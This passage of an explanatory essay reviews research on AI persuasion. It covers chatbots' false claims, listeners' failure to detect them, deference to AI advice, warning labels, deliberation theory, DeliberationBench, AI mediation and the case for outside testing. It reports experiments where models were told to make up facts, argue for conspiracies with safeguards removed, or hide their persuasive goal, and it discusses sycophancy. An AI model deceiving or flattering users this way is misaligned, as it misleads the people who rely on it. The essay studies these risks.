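The inaccurate claims in that study don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They therefore lean towards the view that inaccuracy is a by-product of producing so much information. However, such a small increase in inaccurate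 claims is a weak test of how persuasive lying can be.

False claims seem to add more to an AI's persuasiveness when it argues for a false conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. A standard version of GPT-4o, which was permitted to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. In a later experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It then lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23 per cent to 6 per cent.

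The two studies are compatible if a model makes false claims mainly when few facts support its position. Facts support both sides of most policy questions, so inventing evidence adds little to a model's case for free bus travel. It is much harder to make an accurate case that the moon landing was faked. Listeners would be safest if they noticed when a system had run out of true claims, but it can move on to false ones without slowing down.

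### Checking 37 claims

Suppose that each claim an AI makes has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that an error in one claim doesn't make an error in another more likely. The 10 per cent is only an illustration. The chance that every claim is true is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each claim:

- for 37 claims, 0.9³⁷ ≈ 0.02, or 2 per cent
- for 12 claims, 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, or 28 per cent

At an error rate that many people would accept in casual conversation, the full-speed AI would say something false in almost every conversation. It would make 3.7 false claims per conversation on average, and the slowed version would make 1.2. In practice errors probably come in clusters, because a model that has confused two cities' bus systems will get several facts wrong at once. With clustering, more than 2 per cent of conversations would be completely accurate, but the rest would contain more errors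 on average.

The median conversation in the experiments with the debaters lasted 14 minutes. With 37 claims, that is one every 23 seconds, including the time the listener spends typing. If we assume that looking up a claim takes two minutes, which is probably too low for the finances of a bus network, checking all of them would take 74 minutes. Even at 30 seconds each, checking them would take longer than the conversation.

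A sensible resident would check only a few claims. If she picked five at random and spent ten minutes on them, she would have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. Otherwise, all five would be correct, and she might reasonably trust the remaining 32 more than before. She could ask a second chatbot to check everything in a few seconds, but then she would have to decide whether to trust it.

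### Do listeners notice false claims?

People may need to look claims up, because they seem to be poor at sensing when someone is making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this suspicion and the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, which means that the two measures had a quarter of 1 per cent of their variation in common. Participants also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

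Measurement problems may partly explain the low correlation, because an automated fact-checker makes mistakes and a listener may notice a small error without calling it a lie. But if people were good at detecting inaccuracy, some of that skill should still have shown up across thousands of conversations.

Participants in the conspiracy experiments preferred the AI's less accurate arguments. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues used a model with its safeguards removed. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, 26.5 per cent of its claims were false, compared with 11.8 per cent when it argued against one. Participants nonetheless rated its arguments for the theories higher for quality (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and said those arguments contained more that was new to them. They thought it about equally unbiased in both roles. One reason may be that participants had chosen theories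 they found partly credible, so the AI was agreeing with them when it argued for those theories.

Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16 per cent of participants moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. Participants also wrote better practice social media posts after hearing arguments against the theories, while arguments in favour had little effect on the posts. People may be more careful about what they would repeat in public than about what they tell a researcher they believe.

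People can learn to distrust an unreliable AI if someone shows them its mistakes. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend. Depending on the student's group, it defended the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how far the students still followed the chatbot's advice.

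With this feedback, people followed the consistently correct chatbot 67 per cent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. In a second experiment without feedback, people followed the wrong chatbot 48 per cent of the time and the correct one 38 per cent, a gap the researchers do not treat as a real difference. Participants tended to start with high trust and lower it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. True answers were easier to argue for than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

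The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students, choosing between two answers, had got 47 per cent of them right, which is no better than guessing. The researchers had also told participants not to look anything up. The experiments therefore measured how well people judge an argument about something they don't understand when they have no other information. People often ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't understand it, and political questions rarely have an answer they can look up. If the city abolishes fares, the resident might learn after two years whether traffic fell, but by then she will probably have forgotten who told her that it would.

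Corrections work when people receive them. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. In the experiment with the unsafeguarded model, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had been at the start. This shows that people hadn't become attached to their new beliefs, but not that they had become better judges, since they had no more means of checking the second AI than the first. Their beliefs became more accurate because somebody who knew which claims were false had arranged the correction.

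### Do people weigh the reasons or defer?

A person who accepts advice may have judged the reasons to be good, or may have taken the adviser's word for it, which philosophers call deference. Deference is often sensible. Most people who believe there are more than four states of matter, for example, heard it from a physicist and have never seen the evidence. But deference is only as safe as the adviser is reliable, and a person who defers accepts the advice almost regardless of how good the reasons for it are.

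In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used three experiments on everyday moral dilemmas to try to separate the two. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

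In the first experiment, 189 people read AI-written advice about six dilemmas. The researchers told some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a human with a PhD in philosophy. Participants rated the human as more trustworthy, but the advice influenced them just as much when they thought an AI had written it.

The second experiment tested whether a bad track record would make an AI less persuasive. All 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI questions, and it gave half the participants absurd answers. It advised one participant who had complained about lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice about the main dilemma. People who had seen the absurd answers rated AdviceAI as much worse, but its final advice persuaded them as much as it persuaded everyone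 else.

The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons. One group received good reasons for selling the laptop to the highest bidder. Another received only the recommendation, padded to the same length with a neutral summary of the situation. The last group received ridiculous reasons, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200. The good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the AI's view, while the ridiculous reasons moved them about 7 points away from it.

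Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then go along with it. This would explain why participants rejected the sentient laptop, and why people might accept a false but plausible claim. For example, a claim that bus journeys rose by 30 per cent would not seem odd to a reader, even if it were false.

The experiment is a limited guide to political argument because participants learned little from the good reasons. Everybody already knows that $100 is useful and that breaking a promise might upset an uncle. But a resident who doesn't know how much of the bus budget comes from fares learns something when a chatbot tells her. In the *Science* study, telling models to provide facts and evidence made them more persuasive, which suggests that reasons sometimes matter.

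The follow-up to the debater experiments also offers some evidence that listeners were not purely deferring to the AI. After several months, 14 per cent of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5 per cent of the human persuaders' effect. Opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster than considered ones, so the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' if listeners had been accepting its long messages uncritically.

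People may well weigh an AI system's reasons while deferring to it on the facts. A listener could find its figures relevant and change her mind because of them, while simply trusting that they are correct. That would fit both the persuasive power of information and listeners' failure to notice when it is false, although none of these experiments tested it directly.

### Do labels and warnings help?

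If people can't easily check an AI's claims, a warning might at least remind them to be careful. A good warning would make people more discerning, protecting them from bad arguments without putting them off good ones. Suppose an honest chatbot and a misleading one each shift opinions by 10 points. A warning that cuts both shifts to 5 points has made people more resistant, while one that leaves the honest chatbot's at 10 and cuts the misleading one's to 2 has made them more discerning. To tell the difference, researchers would need to test the same warning with both kinds of chatbot, which the experiments described below did not do.

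The simplest notice says that an AI wrote the message. Early results on such labels were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. In another experiment it describes, the label had little effect on how persuasive people found messages tailored to their personality.

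Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Almost 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but their opinions changed by practically the same amount as those of people who saw no label. The AI label also didn't affect how accurate people thought the message was.

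A label is probably even less useful in a conversation with a chatbot, because people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30 per cent of the people who hadn't seen a label remembered seeing one.

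Warnings about political bias have a larger effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and to stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

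The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent. Without any warning, 34 per cent of participants abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the strongest version. People who saw it also wrote more and argued back more. This may not have been critical thinking, because the chatbot had instructions to tell the truth and, if the economists are right, the warning left more people with a mistaken belief. It also lowered their general trust in AI chatbots and made them less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

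Literacy messages take a more neutral approach by explaining what chatbots can do. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning that language models can make mistakes, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing policy and the other on 15 political topics, the warning cut persuasion by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 59). The study hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

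The warning had no detectable effect on people's general trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was at least somewhat targeted, but they leave open whether it made people more discerning or just more sceptical. General trust is an indirect measure of discernment, since a person can keep trusting AI in general while discounting everything it says about politics, whether true or false. The chatbots in these experiments were always trying to persuade, so the experiments didn't test how the warning would affect people's response to a balanced answer.

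In the second of these experiments, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for. This made no detectable difference, although the groups were small enough that the researchers could have missed a modest one. If a general warning works as well as a specific one, companies could put it on every chatbot without knowing each operator's aims. But then a resident who asked an impartial chatbot about bus fares would see the same warning as one who asked the bus company's chatbot, and both might discount the answer equally.

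In the British disclosure experiment, some participants saw a more specific notice that showed the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and its orders to hide its goal. The chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points, about half as much as with the AI label alone. Participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave early. The notice seemed to work on all 60 issues, although the statistical method pulled the estimates for individual issues towards the average.

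This kind of resistance is easier to justify than the kind that the partisan warning produced. A person who learns that she is hearing an advocate has good reason to suspect that some facts are missing, and to give the argument less weight even if everything in it is true. In that sense she is judging the source more accurately. But the researchers did not test whether participants became better at telling which claims were wrong, so participants might have discounted strong and weak arguments by the same proportion.

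The effect may also wear off as people get used to seeing such notices. And a notice about a chatbot's purpose is reliable only if the operator who writes it is honest. The researchers in this experiment knew their notice was true because they ran the chatbot themselves and quoted its actual instructions. A voter who receives a text from a campaign's chatbot would have to trust the campaign, which is why *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* recommends making such disclosures legally binding and open to audit.

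## How does persuasion by a machine differ from deliberation among people?

Even with a warning label, the resident is alone with the chatbot's argument for free buses. At a public meeting, she would hear the same argument among people who disagree with it, some of whom would know things she doesn't. Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons, answer objections and may change their minds. Two influential theories explain why it should improve judgment, and both suggest that a private chat with an AI lacks some of what makes deliberation work, though much human conversation lacks it too.

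### Lazy arguers and careful listeners

People do badly on simple logic problems and look mainly for evidence that supports what they already think. This is strange if reasoning exists to help a person find the truth. The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), propose that it evolved mainly for arguing with others. Someone who wants to convince a sceptic needs arguments for her own side, so a bias towards that side is useful to her. She can also start with weak arguments, because an argument only has to survive the objections people actually raise. The sceptic doesn't want to be fooled, so he has a reason to be more careful.

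Listeners adjust their trust to a speaker's competence and goodwill, and they compare what they hear with what they already believe. Mercier and Sperber call this "epistemic vigilance". Arguments are useful when listeners don't trust the speaker enough to take a claim on their word. Even a stranger they have no reason to believe can start from something they accept and show that the conclusion follows.

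Their most striking evidence comes from a card puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. About 10 per cent of people solve the puzzle alone, but the success rate reached 80 per cent in groups that discussed it. If groups of five succeeded only when at least one member could already solve the puzzle alone, about 41 per cent of them would succeed (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Transcripts also show that most participants changed their minds only after someone thoroughly convinced them they were wrong.

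Trouche, Johansson, Mercier et al. tested the difference between arguing and listening more directly in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015). Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people. One of these was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they did so more often when their original answer was wrong. Discover's article of the same title points out that about half the participants did notice and that the analysis left them out. They tended to have done well on the problems, so the result may partly describe people who weren't paying much attention.

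The evolutionary part of the theory is harder to test. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people now also use it for reflection and important decisions. If he is right, the resident can do some useful thinking about the chatbot's answer by herself. But the case for discussion doesn't depend much on evolution, because it requires only that people find faults in other people's arguments more easily than in their own.

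### The better argument among equals

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was concerned with what makes an agreement reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains his distinction between strategic and communicative action. In strategic action, a speaker uses other people's desires and fears to get what he wants from them. In communicative action, people cooperate because they freely agree that the goal is reasonable. They take part as equals, and only the better argument should persuade them.

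On this view, anyone who makes a claim takes on a duty to defend it. A speaker implicitly claims that what he says is true, that he is sincere, and that it is appropriate for him to say it, and a listener can challenge any of these. An argument counts as strong only if it has survived serious criticism in a discussion where speakers keep to the issue and respond to relevant challenges. The bus company's chatbot could get every figure right and still be insincere, because the real reason for its advice would be the company's instruction to favour free fares.

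Habermas first called the conditions for such a discussion an "ideal speech situation". He later dropped the phrase because it suggested a standard that real discussions had to meet or approach. He came to see the conditions as assumptions that people can't avoid making when they argue seriously, even though the assumptions are never quite true. He also accepted strategic behaviour in settings such as markets, where everyone understands that the others are pursuing their own success. A bus company that openly advertises free fares is therefore doing nothing unusual, unlike one that uses a chatbot to conceal its involvement.

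Even a perfect discussion might not change what anyone does. Habermas (1998) wrote of the "weak force" of reasons in moral matters, and did not think agreement led directly to action. The petition experiments also found a gap between changing people's opinions and getting them to act.

### What a private chat lacks

Neither theory comes with a checklist, but together they imply some conditions for a useful exchange of reasons:

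- Speakers have to face objections, or they will never improve on their first lazy arguments.
- They need something to lose by misleading people, such as a reputation.
- Several independent voices should take part, because people with different knowledge catch different mistakes.
- An audience should hear the claims, so that someone who knows better can object.

A chatbot handles objections better than a leaflet or television advert, since the resident can raise one and get an immediate answer. But she can raise only the objections that occur to her. She won't ask about the neighbouring city's passenger survey because she has never heard of it, whereas a bus driver at a public meeting might bring it up. The exchange is also one-sided if the operator has fixed the conclusion in advance, because her objections can change the chatbot's next reply but not the position it argues for.

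Listeners' failure to notice an AI's false claims seems hard to reconcile with Mercier and Sperber's theory, which might seem to predict that the resident will notice them because she is judging someone else's argument. The likely explanation is that the card puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, whereas careful thought alone can't tell the resident how many people took the bus in another city last year. Mercier and Sperber draw their clearest evidence about groups from problems with a demonstrably correct answer, and they report very mixed results for group tasks in general.

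A chatbot with no side to argue may instead agree with the user too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Mercier and Sperber report that when members of a group already agree, discussion tends to strengthen their opinion, because they give each other new arguments and nobody tests them. A person and an agreeable chatbot may act like a very small version of such a group. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) compares such a chat to reasoning alone, except that the chatbot supplies the person with fluent reasons. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) considers language models poor challengers within a discussion and recommends using them beforehand to help each person examine her own reasoning.

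A neighbour who invents bus figures risks their reputation, because they will meet the resident again, perhaps after she has looked the figures up. The chatbot has no such reputation to protect, and a false claim in a private chat harms its company's reputation only if somebody discovers the error and traces it back. In the experiments with consistently wrong assistants, students learned to distrust the chatbot only when researchers showed them the correct answers.

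Independent advisers are valuable because they make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If all three make the same errors, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. Ten thousand residents who consult the same model are closer to the second case. Consulting another company's model would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

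Finally, a private chat has no audience. If a chatbot gives those ten thousand residents the same false figure in separate conversations, the one person who works in the bus company's accounts office may never see it. Even if she does, she can correct it only for herself. Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, has a related worry, that AI systems select different facts for different people and leave them without the common ground that public discussion requires. He presents this as a theoretical framework, so it gives a reason to look for the effect but no evidence of its size.

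### How often do people deliberate?

A doorstep canvasser also fails to meet most of these conditions. He argues one side, nobody else is listening, and the householder may never see him again. The experiments with debaters and canvassers compared two kinds of private advocacy, so they show little about how AI compares with a good public discussion.

Good public discussions are rare, partly because they are expensive. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe a choice between real deliberation for a few people and superficial participation for many. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Town halls are open to more people, but favour those with free time, confidence and skill at speaking, and tend to leave out shift workers and people who aren't fluent in the language. Online, a few very active users can dominate. Friends and colleagues may also punish disagreement,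 in which case something other than the better argument moves people.

People may also avoid discussions that would help them. In a reply to critics, Mercier and Sperber (2019) write that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. A resident who expects a meeting about bus fares to be a shouting match will probably stay at home, and she may well be right about that meeting. If she didn't ask a chatbot about the fares, she might not ask anyone.

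### Comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls

Deliberative polls offer a better standard for comparison than ordinary talk. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, receives balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. The purpose is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that this "considered" opinion belongs to a hypothetical public, and that participants still have to choose among options that somebody else wrote.

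Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested whether conversations with AI move opinion in the same way. They took their standard from four American polls:

| Deliberative poll | Year | Participants | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room | 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy | 2021 | 962 | Emissions targets and energy sources |
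| America in One Room: Democratic Reform | 2022 | 582 | Voting systems and voting rules |
| Meta Community Forum | 2023 | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave |

They took 65 proposals from these polls, covering 12 topics. One would tax the wealth of the richest Americans, another would make federal election day a national holiday, and more than half were about chatbots.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1) and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, while the rest formed a control group and talked about travel. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. According to the version of *DeliberationBench* with supplementary materials, the researchers told the models in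 the policy conversations only to keep their name and company secret. They encouraged participants to explore their own views with the chatbot as a discussion partner. Because the models weren't told to persuade, the conversations were much closer to ordinary use than those in experiments where models are told to do so.

About 44 per cent of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages aren't comparable with the persuasive effects in other experiments, because they include movement in either direction and don't subtract the change in the control group.

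The proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations, and this association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The people who talked about travel showed no significant association, so Hewitt and colleagues attributed the similarity to discussion of the issues. That is the most natural explanation, but the travel group was only a third as large as the other group, so a similar association would have been harder to detect there.

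The standard deviation of people's ratings, which measures their spread, rose after the AI conversations by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot ones, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 after the deliberative polls. The average can change by the same amount whether opinions converge or spread out. For example, four people who rate a proposal 3, 4, 6 and 7 have an average of 5. Their average rises to 5.5 if their ratings change to 5, 5, 6 and 6, which are closer together, or to 2, 4, 7 and 9, which are further apart.

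The evidence for the rise in spread is weaker than the evidence for the association. The rise was significant when the researchers compared ratings before and after the conversation, but not when they compared it with the travel group (p = 0.07). In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hewitt and colleagues also measured the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. It narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and barely changed after the AI conversations.

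Sycophancy could explain the difference, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone would push people on both sides toward more extreme views. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not confirm it. The difference could also arise because members of a discussion group hear the same arguments and so drift in the same direction, while each chatbot user has a different conversation. A narrower spread isn't obviously better, since people in a group may converge because someone made a good argument or because they don't want to be the odd one out.

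### What the correlation can show

A correlation compares the pattern of changes across proposals, so it can be high even if the AI generally pushes opinion in one direction. Suppose that support for three proposals changes by +1, 0 and −1 in a deliberative poll, and by +0.8, +0.5 and +0.2 after AI conversations. The correlation is perfect, yet the AI has raised support for a proposal that lost support in the poll. A model slanted on one proposal out of 65 could also have a high correlation. The resident therefore can't use the benchmark to judge whether a particular answer about buses is fair.

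The correlation also doesn't show that people changed their minds for the same reasons. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023, so the models may have learned from articles about them, or from the same experts who informed the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ and advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. They treat a good match as initial evidence that an AI's influence is acceptable, and a large mismatch as a reason to investigate, especially if it benefits the company that made the model.

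They also acknowledge problems with the standard itself. Somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The idea of deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. And an AI might occasionally improve on the poll by telling people something important that the briefing materials missed, but it would score worse on the benchmark for doing so.

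The six models had very similar effects on opinion. They differed on one topic out of 12, but that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Participants nonetheless found some models more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, so their impressions of a model were a poor guide to its influence. The similarity in effects is reassuring to anyone who fears that one company's model has an unusual political effect. It also suggests that a second chatbot may not give a very independent opinion, although six accurate advisers would resemble each other too.

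### AI as a mediator

An AI can also help people argue with each other without taking a side itself. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built in 2024. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains how it works. Participants write down their opinions, and the system drafts a statement of what they have in common. They can then criticise the draft, and the system revises it. To choose between possible statements, it predicts how each participant would rate them. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and it wrote them in seconds instead of minutes.

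Habermas might have doubted that the Habermas Machine deserves its name, because participants write to the machine and never have to answer each other. The procedure finds a statement they can accept, but it doesn't test whether their reasons for accepting it are good. A vague statement could do well by avoiding the disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* leaves other parts of deliberation, such as access to trustworthy information, to human moderators or separate systems. But a mediator has one advantage over an advocate, because all participants can check whether the statement represents their own view, which they know better than anyone else does.

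Enríquez and colleagues argue more broadly for AI that facilitates deliberation. They want it to summarise thousands of contributions, keep discussions civil and prompt people to reflect when they first meet a contentious topic. Human staff would be far too expensive at that scale. In their view, AI should not reach conclusions for participants, because the benefits of deliberation come from people doing the work of understanding and justification themselves. They accept that users may enjoy being agreed with more than being challenged.

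Summarising is the riskiest of these tasks. Enríquez and colleagues note that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views. In a discussion of bus fares, a summary might report that residents want cheaper travel and omit the night-shift workers who would rather pay a fare and have a bus at 4 a.m. One of those workers would probably notice the omission in a group of 12, but most people in a group of 12,000 would not know what was missing. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore let such a summary suggest directions to a community, but never bind it to a decision. They also warn that officials could use one to justify a decision they had already made.

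Experiments on whether facilitation works have had mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups chose between candidates, one of whom was the correct choice. Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) chose correctly, compared with 52 of 92 (56.5 per cent) with AI facilitation. The odds of a correct decision were 2.7 times as high with facilitation, although the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 5.6.

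*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies, with 879 people in all, in which groups of three divided real money between charities, $7,200 in total. AI facilitation did not significantly improve agreement. Participants still preferred it, mostly because they found it more inclusive, but neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion". They also found that the AI measurably steered the groups.

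The results may differ because the tasks did. When a question has a correct answer, a facilitator can help a group find it by getting people to share what they know. Choosing between a children's charity and an animal charity depends more on what people value, and a group that still disagrees after a good discussion hasn't necessarily failed. The second experiment also gives a reason not to judge a mediator by how much people like it. A mediator can steer people without being assigned a side, so mediators may need checking as well as advocates.

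### Do people accept political outreach by AI?

A campaign's chatbot might persuade people who still think it shouldn't have contacted them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue they cared about. Each participant then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk to them, using either a human or an AI chatbot. The campaign's stated aim was either to inform or to persuade. Participants rated the campaign on seven-point scales.

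Using AI lowered the campaign's acceptability by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. Participants also thought worse of the organisation behind the campaign, expected less benefit from the conversation and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. An open intention to persuade had a similar effect on acceptability, but it made people feel a much greater threat to their freedom of opinion than AI did (0.87 and 0.79 points, compared with 0.19 and 0.27). People seem to object to persuasion mainly because they feel pressured, and to AI mainly because they consider it an unsuitable participant. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the objection to AI arises partly because listeners can hold a human campaigner to account.

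The researchers expected the combination of AI and persuasion to be especially unpopular, but found no sign of this in either country. In Britain, the combination was less unpopular than the two separate effects would suggest.

AI had no detectable effect on people's willingness to take part, so disapproval may be weak protection against persuasion. However, participants only imagined the conversation, and they might respond differently to a real text message. Expectations can also differ from experience. Earlier research by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a deliberation with an AI facilitator and expected it to be worse, whereas the participants who divided money between charities preferred having an AI facilitator.

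In Britain, the more people usually avoided political conversations, the more willing they were to talk to an AI relative to a human. The American results leaned the same way but were not statistically significant. The absence of an audience may be part of the appeal for people who find political arguments uncomfortable.

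## Does persuasive power make outside scrutiny necessary?

Public dislike of AI persuasion doesn't show that anyone should test it. The usual argument for testing is that if a system is persuasive and people can't tell when it is wrong, someone else should examine its reasons. But people may mean several different things by this, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

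### Three separate claims

Someone who thinks that persuasive AI needs outside scrutiny could be claiming any of the following:

- A listener has no justification for believing what a persuasive AI tells her until other people have tested its reasons.
- Developers ought to submit their systems to outside testing.
- Governments should make testing a condition of deployment, so that nobody may release a system before it has passed.

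The claim about the listener doesn't entail the other two. A newspaper reader has no justification for believing her horoscope, but it doesn't follow that the newspaper must have its astrologer tested, let alone that the law should forbid publishing his column until he passes. She can decline to believe it, and the resident with the bus question can suspend judgment or read the city's accounts. The resident's poor grounds for belief give the developer a duty only if people will believe the chatbot anyway, this will do some harm, and the developer is the right party to prevent it.

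An AI developer can have a duty to accept outside testing even if listeners already have good reason to trust its system. A diner may have every reason to trust a restaurant where she has eaten safely for 20 years, but the owner still ought to let hygiene inspectors in. This duty doesn't settle when the testing should happen. Inspectors visit restaurants that are already serving food, whereas medicines usually have to go through trials before anyone may sell them. Requiring tests before chatbots are deployed would treat them like medicines, and justifying that takes a further argument about the harm an untested chatbot could do.

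The claim that nobody can reasonably believe an untested source is too strong, because nobody could then believe a tester's report until someone had tested the tester. *Sophistry on steroids?* (McKenna 2025) imagines a chatbot that gives a user good arguments for lower taxes on the rich. The user thinks them over and becomes less sure that those taxes should rise. McKenna sees nothing irrational in this. He accepts that people often have to judge a factual argument by the credibility of its source, but humans also lie and make mistakes, so this counts against AI only if AI is much less reliable than they are. Still, a listener who can't check a persuasive AI's reasons should usually be less confident than the AI has made her feel.

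### The argument for testing

The modest claim is the starting point of the main argument, which has four premises:

1. Being convinced by a very skilled persuader is weak evidence that the persuader is right.
2. Listeners can't make up for this by screening the reasons themselves.
3. One system's errors repeat across millions of users.
4. The companies that build these systems have interests of their own.

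The conclusion is that someone other than the listener and the developer should test the system. Premises 1 and 2 are about what a listener can know, and premises 3 and 4 are supposed to explain why the limits on her knowledge should concern anyone else.

### How much should being convinced count?

Suppose the resident thinks it equally likely that free buses would or wouldn't reduce traffic, and a speaker then convinces her that they would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the confidence she should now have. In terms of odds, it is:

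odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that the speaker convinces her if he is right ÷ chance that he convinces her if he is wrong)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a speaker convinces a listener when he is right, divided by the chance that he convinces her when he is wrong. If a speaker convinces 30 per cent of listeners when he is right and 15 per cent when he is wrong, his ratio is 2. When he convinces a listener, even odds that he is right become 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. A more skilled speaker might convince 48 per cent when he is right and 44 per cent when he is wrong. His ratio is about 1.09, so even odds rise to a probability of only about 52 per cent. He is much more likely to convince a listener, but when he does, she learns almost nothing about whether he is right.

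Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose each speaker argues for a truth in front of 100 people and for a falsehood in front of another 100. The skilled speaker convinces 92 people, 48 of them (52%) of the truth. The weaker speaker convinces only 45, but 30 of them (67%) of the truth.

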